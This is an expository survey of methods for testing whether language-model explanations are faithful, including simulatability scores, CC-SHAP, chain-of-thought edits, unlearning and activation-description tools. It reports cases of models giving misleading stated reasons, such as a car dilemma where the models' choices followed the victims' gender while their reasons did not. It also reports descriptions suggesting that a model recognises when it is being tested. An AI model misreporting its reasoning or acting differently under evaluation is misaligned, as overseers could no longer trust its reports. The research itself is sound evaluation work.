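Generality matters because a very narrow explanation can be precise but tell the reader little. By one of the paper's similarity measures, "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct content words, so their similarity is 1/3 and the generality of the pair is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

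In their main example, someone asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

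Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and chains of thought did little better than explanations written after the answer. Precision had no correlation with plausibility, so training a model to please its raters would not necessarily improve precision. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can at least detect bad explanations.

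An observer can mispredict a model even when the explanation is not at fault. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", an observer would infer that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that has not learned that pigs are omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret, because precision does not measure how often the observer would have been right without the explanation.

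### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues built that comparison into their measure and kept the related questions close to the original. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The reference model, which is the model under evaluation, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator selects a counterfactual input, a similar question from the same dataset.
3. A predictor sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the new question. It predicts the reference model's new answer once without the explanation and once with it.
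4. The reference model answers the new question, which settles whether each prediction was right.

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a predictor correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 76% with them, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20, so the explanations reduced the predictor's errors by a fifth. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions less accurate. Dividing by the baseline error rate makes easy and hard datasets easier to compare, but the score becomes fragile when baseline accuracy is high. A rise from 98.0% to 98.4% also scores 0.20, although it amounts to only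 four more correct predictions in 1,000.

Six of the seven datasets are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee resignations, income and bank marketing. Mayne and colleagues turned each row into a short description and paired rows that differ in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of computer-generated dilemmas for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The employee records are also synthetic, so only five datasets contain real cases.

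Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, for 7,000 in all. The 18 reference models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five smaller or cheaper models served as predictors.

### What the explanations were worth

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSG ranging from 0.11 to 0.37, corresponding to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the predictors except in the last column.

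| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

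Scores rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but not in every family. A Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest overall, and among the Claude models, the mid-sized Sonnet (0.34) scored higher than both the smaller Haiku (0.27) and the larger Opus. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made no clear difference to its score.

The subject mattered more. Average NSG was 0.43 on diabetes and 0.06 on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. The 12-billion-parameter version scored −0.30 on the dilemmas, and reporting only its overall average of 0.34 would hide this.

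Scores fall short of perfect partly because models answer inconsistently, which an explanation of a single answer can't fully predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by sampling two models repeatedly. A predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question would have scored 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' actual scores were around 0.35, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the gap.

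The last column of the table gives what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading explanations, those after which all five predictors are wrong. The name is a little strong, because an explanation is counted even if all five would also have been wrong without it. Some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

One of the car dilemmas produced clearly misleading explanations. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same professions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude cited a principle against actively causing direct harm, and GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason, that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to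 swerve. Their stated reasons still favoured the barrier, but in both versions the models chose the option that killed the men.

Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both are. On the income questions, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to race, sex or age had almost no effect. Hidden social bias is therefore not the usual source of misleading explanations in these data. Models seem to have had the most trouble explaining how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

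### Do models know something about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If the reference model has no special knowledge of itself, the replacement should help predictors equally well. They also excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

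It worked slightly less well for all five families, even when the outside model was stronger:

| Family of the reference model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, outside explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.043 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 0.027 |

A question about an employee shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman with an entry-level job and a low salary would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having worked there for less than two years, while Sonnet put most weight on her pay and job level being low for someone of her age and education. In the second version of the question, she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted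 that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

The advantage is statistically clear but small. Explanations from other models, which had no access to the reference model's computation, provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what NSG measures is therefore information that another capable model could supply from the question and the answer.

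Mayne and colleagues interpret the remainder as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from the models' private chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had an advantage. A more modest interpretation is that a model that has learned to associate short service with resignation will tend both to use length of service and to mention it, without inspecting its own computation. This would be compatible with Herrewijnen and colleagues' position that models have no special access to their own workings. The information is useful under either interpretation to someone who only wants to predict the model.

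### What the predictor contributes

The score depends on which model is the predictor. Averaged over the reference models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The corresponding NSGs are about 0.34 and 0.23, so normalization does not remove the difference. However, the ranking of models by explanation quality was largely the same across the five predictors, so comparing models using the same predictors is safer than relying on any single score.

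The predictors also shared a bias towards forecasting that the reference model would change its answer. When it kept its answer, they wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit of the explanations. But a text that merely defended the original answer might also reduce these errors, even if it contained nothing true about the model. Testing the predictors with a placebo explanation, which has the form of a reason but carries no information about the decision, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

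In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in a related test, in which language models had to predict how a classifier would label short texts. The predictors could ignore the explanations and label the texts themselves. The researchers chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With no examples or explanations, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must also have guessed many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little, and their content hardly seemed to matter. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both averaged 0.712 on that group of classes.

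Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but reintroduces leakage. An explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon" beat every real explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend adding such a baseline, using several predictors, choosing tasks that predictors cannot easily solve, and including many examples the model gets wrong. They tested only predictors without reasoning and with at most 15 billion parameters, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

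Mayne and colleagues' test is less exposed to this shortcut. It subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without the explanation, and the reference models averaged only 39% to 68% accuracy on the six tables, so the correct answer was a poor guide to the model's answer. An explanation can still help by teaching the predictor about the task. Hong and Roth (2026) measured this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. A chain of thought from Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and about two other models by an average of 18.2 points.

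Hong and Roth also compared ways of putting feature attributions into words. A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence from the passage gave a gain of 16.9 points for Llama 3, but the gain was 1.7 points when a language model rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The rewriting may have lost detail that the predictor needed.

### How the choice of questions changes the score

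NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let the new question differ from the original in more features, so an evaluator should report how many features differed alongside the score. Very similar questions are a poor test of an explanation, because if the model almost always repeats its answer, a predictor can foresee it without one.

The tables also make the task unusually simple, since each case has between 8 and 13 features and the model has two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues tried one dataset without a table, a set of questions about social stereotypes with counterfactuals written by a language model. Qwen 3 32B scored 0.09 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.03, much closer to the scores on the car dilemmas than to those on the medical tables. Extending the measure to free text, where many different answers could count as the same, remains an open problem.

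The format of the explanation has no consistent effect across these tests. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations addressed to the user gave a higher NSG than the private chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. In Hong and Roth's test on Wikipedia passages, the chains of thought were far better, with 24.0 points versus 3.2 when the model was Llama 3.

### When people do the predicting

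Nearly all of these results come from language models predicting language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers the same task. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues found the same when they used language models in place of human readers of electricity forecasts.

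The volunteers' written comments help explain the result. Explanations were useful when they gave a rule that covered the follow-up question, but were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. Sometimes they misled the volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

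Language models gained far more from explanations on this task than people did. Averaged across the types of follow-up question, the improvement was about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the items that people also judged, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no guesses. Chen and colleagues had reported better agreement, with GPT-4 matching human annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another. However, their annotators had to decide what an explanation logically implied, which is a narrower task than guessing what a model will say. An NSG from model predictors is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much people would gain. Separate experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI system.

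### Prediction and the computation behind it

A faithful explanation can fail these tests. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of all the model's weights, which describes the model perfectly but would not help a person predict its answers. Honest uncertainty is also hard to score. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked its answer arbitrarily, and its answer to one follow-up question cannot show whether that was true. A fairer test would repeat the question many times and compare the spread of answers with the predictor's expectations.

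An unfaithful explanation can also score well on NSG, because NSG measures whether an explanation conveys the pattern in a model's answers, and different computations can produce the same pattern. For example, Claude's false claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would still help someone who had never learned addition to predict its other sums.

This matters more to someone checking whether a model is hiding its reasons than to a hospital that wants to know how a model will treat the next patient. Mayne and colleagues point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport, and that nobody yet knows how faithfulness without such an incentive relates to faithfulness with one. Their measure is also an average, so a model with a good NSG can still mislead all five predictors in one case out of fifteen, and the score does not identify those cases.

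## Comparing an explanation with the computation inside the model

Edited inputs and prediction tests cannot determine how a model reached a particular answer, because different computations can give the same answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests measure self-consistency (whether a model's answers and explanations fit together) rather than faithfulness.

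A contradiction between a model's answer and its explanation is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but consistency is much weaker evidence that it is faithful. Different parts of the network could produce the answer and the explanation, and the two could still agree because developers train both to resemble what people write. An explanation that passes a consistency test may also fail after the next edit to the input. Parcalabescu and Frank compare these tests to a police interview and would prefer something closer to a lie detector.

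The argument applies mainly to claims about mechanism. If changing the patient's age changes the diagnosis, the test has still established a fact about the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a claim about such behaviour, not about internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank also concede that nobody knows how much the two computations would have to share for an explanation to count as faithful.

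### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether a model relies on the same parts of the input when it answers and when it explains. It works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

1. Calculate the SHAP value of every input token for the answer, using a random sample of the possible subsets.
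2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that only the proportions remain.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Compare the two sets of proportions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

In symbols, with *φⱼᵗ* as the SHAP value of input token *j* for output token *t*, and *T* as the number of output tokens:

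$$c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\phi_j^{\,t}}{\sum_i|\phi_i^{\,t}|}\qquad\quad \text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\left(c^{\text{answer}},\,c^{\text{explanation}}\right)$$

Suppose that in the heart-disease case the proportions for the answer are 0.40 for age, 0.30 for chest pain, 0.20 for the ST segment, and 0.05 each for blood pressure and cholesterol. For the explanation they are, in the same order, 0.05, 0.35, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25. The score is 0.70, which looks fairly high even though the explanation omits age, the most important factor in the answer. Chest pain and the ST segment account for most of the agreement.

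The calculation also leaves out the meaning of the explanation. A model might rely heavily on the patient's age while writing "age played no part", and that would raise the score if age had also driven the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank see it as an advantage that nobody has to interpret the text, but it also lets a false statement score well if it names a factor that affected the answer.

The tests covered 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On the three tasks in the main results, average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, and model size made no clear difference. Many of the models could barely do the tasks. On a sentence comparison task with three possible answers, accuracy ranged from 21% to 54%, so some low scores may come from models that had no consistent way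 of answering.

CC-SHAP requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its weights. It runs the model many times, which takes about four minutes per example. A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depended on similar parts of the input, but not what the network did with them. Parcalabescu and Frank classify their own measure as another test of self-consistency.

### Editing the chain of thought

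A chain of thought allows a more direct check, because an evaluator can edit the reasoning before the model gives its answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such edits in 2023: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, replacing the text with dots, and rewording its beginning. An unchanged answer after one of the first three edits suggests that the model did not need the written reasoning. Rewording should not change the answer, because the meaning stays the same.

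Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the inserted mistake with a simple calculation. A model works out 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The evaluator changes the result to 8, and the model still answers 6. The test counts this chain of thought as unfaithful. But the model may have multiplied the same three numbers internally. If so, the original text described its method correctly, even though the model didn't need that text to reach the answer.

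This ambiguity is common because models can answer many test questions without writing out any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought improved accuracy only marginally. The verdict can also depend heavily on which edit a test uses. Parcalabescu and Frank found that GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed almost none of the tests that require the answer to change and almost all of those that require it to stay the same, because its answers hardly change whatever the edit.

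A changed answer can also mislead. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that a planted mistake may draw the model away from reasoning it would otherwise have used. The test does establish whether the answer depends on the written text, which is useful to someone who plans to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. The evaluator only needs to be able to see the full chain of thought and make the model continue from an altered one.

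### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the same information in the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues therefore tried to remove it from the weights as well:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, and again with a chain of thought. Only questions on which the two answers agree go forward.
2. A program splits the chain of thought into sentences.
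3. For each sentence separately, a short round of training makes its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less likely in that context. The training changes only one part of each layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts, and a penalty keeps the model's other output close to normal.
4. The altered model answers the question directly, without a chain of thought.

If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful, and a chain counts as faithful if it contains at least one such sentence. A finer score measures how much the probability of the original answer falls.

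The method depends on unlearning that is effective and narrow, so Tutek and colleagues tested for both. Unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and task. The altered models gave the same answers as before to at least 95% of a set of other questions from the same task, and their scores on a general knowledge exam changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

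The experiment covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and up to 250 questions from each of four tasks: two on science (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA), one on sports, and one that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA). Each cell gives two percentages: first the share of chains of thought that counted as faithful under unlearning, then the share that did under Lanham and colleagues' method of inserting mistakes.

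| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning gave a higher faithfulness figure than editing the text in 12 of the 16 cases. Tutek and colleagues conclude that editing the text may underestimate faithfulness, and they treat their own figures as a lower bound. An answer can stay the same after unlearning because the explanation was unfaithful, but also because the unlearning failed or the model had another way to reach the answer.

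The figures may also be too high. Unlearning a sentence changed about 2.7% of the answers to the other questions, averaged over all models and tasks. A chain of thought had about five sentences, so at that rate an answer with no connection to the reasoning would change at least once about 13% of the time. Some sentences also state the answer, and unlearning "so the answer is B" could make B less likely however the model arrived at it. A useful control would be to unlearn a sentence that favours the same answer for a reason the model never gave.

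The altered models' new chains of thought give some evidence that unlearning had a deeper effect. When the answer had changed both with and without a chain of thought, a language model judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases. People were poor at spotting the influential sentences. Their ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned that sentence.

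This method requires access to the model's weights and a separate round of training for every sentence. It also excludes questions on which a chain of thought changes the answer, which are the questions where the written reasoning is most likely to influence the model's decision. Zaman and Srivastava note this restriction too.

### Describing neurons

Other researchers describe the model's parts in words instead of using the model's own account. A neuron is a single unit of the network that produces a number, called its activation, for each token the model reads. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL with phrases such as "days of the week".

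The neuron descriptions were scored with a simulatability test, applied to individual neurons instead of a whole model. GPT-4 read a description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of ten text excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They replaced the graded prediction with a simpler test of whether the neuron responds to everything the description covers and to nothing else. For each description, they collected sentences containing words it covered and sentences in which the neuron was active. The neurons responded to 64% of the words their descriptions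 covered, and the descriptions covered only half of what the neurons responded to. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description with such errors can still get a high simulation score because ten excerpts rarely contain the cases that would expose them. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts mention 2001, five random excerpts will include a mention about 5% of the time, so the false half of the description usually goes untested. Among the 300 descriptions, simulation scores had almost no correlation (−0.1) with accuracy on the stricter test.

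A neuron can also respond to a concept without the model using that response. Huang and colleagues tested for this by transplanting activations. For example, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" but set the chosen neurons to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from those neurons, it should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, though it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A description that fails this test may still be correct about when the neuron is active, but it doesn't explain the model's answer.

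The descriptions can also be ambiguous. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" does not make clear whether the neuron should respond to 1995. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to".

Researchers score descriptions of features in a similar way. Here, features are directions in a model's activations that researchers extract with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, not the input features of earlier sections. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI's researchers that a description's success at predicting a direction's activity does not show whether it describes what the direction does or only what occurs alongside it.

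### Describing whole activations

Newer methods describe the complete list of numbers that a layer of the network holds at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together for this purpose. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Their score is the share of variance explained:

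$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation. A system scores 0 if it always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A text can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well rebuilding separates correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Correct descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons.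 Against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one to four false claims, they won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Better evidence comes from editing a description and feeding the result back into the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, converted both versions of the description into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time. A successful edit shows that the edited content can influence the output, but not that the rest of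 the description is accurate.

### Whether the descriptions add anything to the prompt

An activation contains much information about the text that produced it, so a description of the activation may be accurate and still only repeat what was in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of describing activations on factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations, the same percentage that Llama 3 answered correctly when given only the text.

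They then trained one model on facts about invented people and asked a second, describing model, which did not know those facts, to read them from the first model's activations. The describing model got none right for the most thoroughly invented set. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model knew the facts, and it stated them even though the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Both experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and methods older than natural language autoencoders, but they show that a fluent description can come from the describing model's own knowledge.

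Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found opposing evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore held information that Qwen did not report when asked. But the information was also in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 extracted it from there much more accurately. The descriptions would therefore have added little for an evaluator with access to a stronger model.

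Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during training. They had to limit this to a short final phase because doing it for longer made the descriptions vague.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

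The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Activations may not contain such links, or current tools may fail to detect them. The same kinds of tools had worked well for finding habits that researchers had trained into a model, where the habit appears as a concept unrelated to the prompt.

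Karvonen and colleagues' test covers only behaviours with a cause that an edit can isolate, and it bars the tools from intervening in the model, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. Their results are still a reason to give a second model the transcript alone before concluding that a description reveals anything about the first model's internals. Questioning the model directly is another simple comparison. In a single informal trial in *Activation Oracles* (2025), direct questioning detected invented facts about a film roughly as well as a tool that read the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes a third check, in which the evaluator presents the same words after different earlier text and sees whether the description changes.

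These controls matter most when an evaluator can't establish the right answer by making an edit, for example when they suspect that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations referred to being tested more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the scenarios were more realistic. However, a careful reader of the transcripts might have noticed the same differences. The references also became more or less frequent, as predicted, when the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals for recognising a test. This result is harder to attribute to the prompt, but it doesn't show whether those signals amount to a belief by the model that it is being tested.

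## Checking the faithfulness tests on models whose reasons are known

Nobody knows an ordinary model's actual reasons for a decision, so a faithfulness score can't be checked against them. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) point out that most papers introducing a metric only report its scores or compare them with those of older metrics. That comparison is little help if the older metrics are also wrong.

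One remedy is to build a model whose reasons the evaluator already knows. Suppose an evaluator trains one copy of the heart-disease model to decide by age alone and another to decide by chest pain alone. Both copies answer "disease" for a 70-year-old with chest pain. The explanation "because of the patient's age" is true only of the first copy, and "because of the chest pain" is true only of the second. A sound metric should score the age explanation above the chest-pain explanation on the first copy and below it on the second. A metric that merely gives higher scores to longer or smoother sentences will rank the two explanations the same way on both copies, so it will be wrong on one of them.

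### Causal diagnosticity

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a benchmark on this idea. They started from diagnosticity, an existing measure of how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Earlier researchers had applied it to feature attributions, using random numbers as the unfaithful examples. Random words would not pass for an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava edited facts in the model instead, and called the result causal diagnosticity:

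$$D(\mathcal F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u_i,\,v_i)\in Z}\mathbb 1\bigl[\mathcal F_M(u_i)>\mathcal F_M(v_i)\bigr]$$

Here *M* is the edited model, *uᵢ* is an explanation that states the reason planted in the model, and *vᵢ* is one that states a different reason for the same answer. *F* is the metric, *Z* is the set of pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 when the metric ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. A graded metric that ranks pairs at random would score about 0.5.

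Suppose a metric ranks 62 of 100 pairs correctly. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 9.5 percentage points, so its true rate probably lies between 52% and 72%. Guessing would produce 62 or more correct pairs only about 1% of the time. The metric therefore seems to detect something, but it ranks 38 pairs wrongly, which makes it a poor guide to any single explanation. If it had instead ranked 31 of 50 pairs correctly, which is also 62%, the margin would be 13.5 points and guessing could plausibly explain the result.

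The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Fact checking.** The question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" One model has the planted fact that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "no".
- **Analogy.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". In one model Paris is still the capital of France. In the other it is only a French city, which is enough to give the same answer.
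- **Counting.** The model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays at two after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
- **Multi-step reasoning.** The question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The planted facts give Genghis Khan seven children or eleven, both more than Caesar's three.

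In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put each planted fact at the start of the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves, because a model's own explanation may not mention the planted fact. They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
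|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 75 / 42 | 50 / 30 | 47 / 29 | 49 / 47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 82 / 28 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 27 | 52 / 47 |
| Inserting a mistake | 49 / 41 | 58 / 60 | 58 / 42 | 44 / 55 |
| Rewording it | 56 / 56 | 56 / 51 | 61 / 58 | 51 / 54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 56 / 60 | 32 / 94 | 54 / 51 | 49 / 54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55 / 54 | 35 / 90 | 55 / 47 | 48 / 56 |

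Rewording was the most reliable metric, scoring above 50% in all eight measurements, five of them statistically significant. Even at its best, 61%, it ranked about two pairs in five wrongly. No metric clearly beat guessing on the multi-step questions, although that task had only 200 pairs and a margin of error of about 7 points.

Other metrics varied widely between the two models. The metric that replaces the text with dots ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. An error rate of 72% means that the metric is responding to something other than faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that a model given a truncated explanation may react to how odd the text looks as well as to the missing content.

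The scores also depended on how Zaman and Srivastava planted the facts. When they changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the fact-checking score for the dots test fell from 82% to 46%, and the score for cutting the reasoning short fell from 75% to 48%. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores, but that figure depends heavily on two metrics that scored near zero both times. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.4.

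### Ties and failed edits

The two metrics near zero are the counterfactual test, which scored 0% on every task, and simulatability, which never exceeded 8%. The scoring rule is probably the main reason these scores are so low. A pair counts as correct only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so every tie is a failure, and yes-or-no metrics produce many ties. The counterfactual test tends to give both explanations in a pair the same result because they are prewritten and unlikely to contain a randomly inserted adverb. Simulatability produces ties because both explanations support the same answer, so a predictor that reads either one will usually predict that answer.

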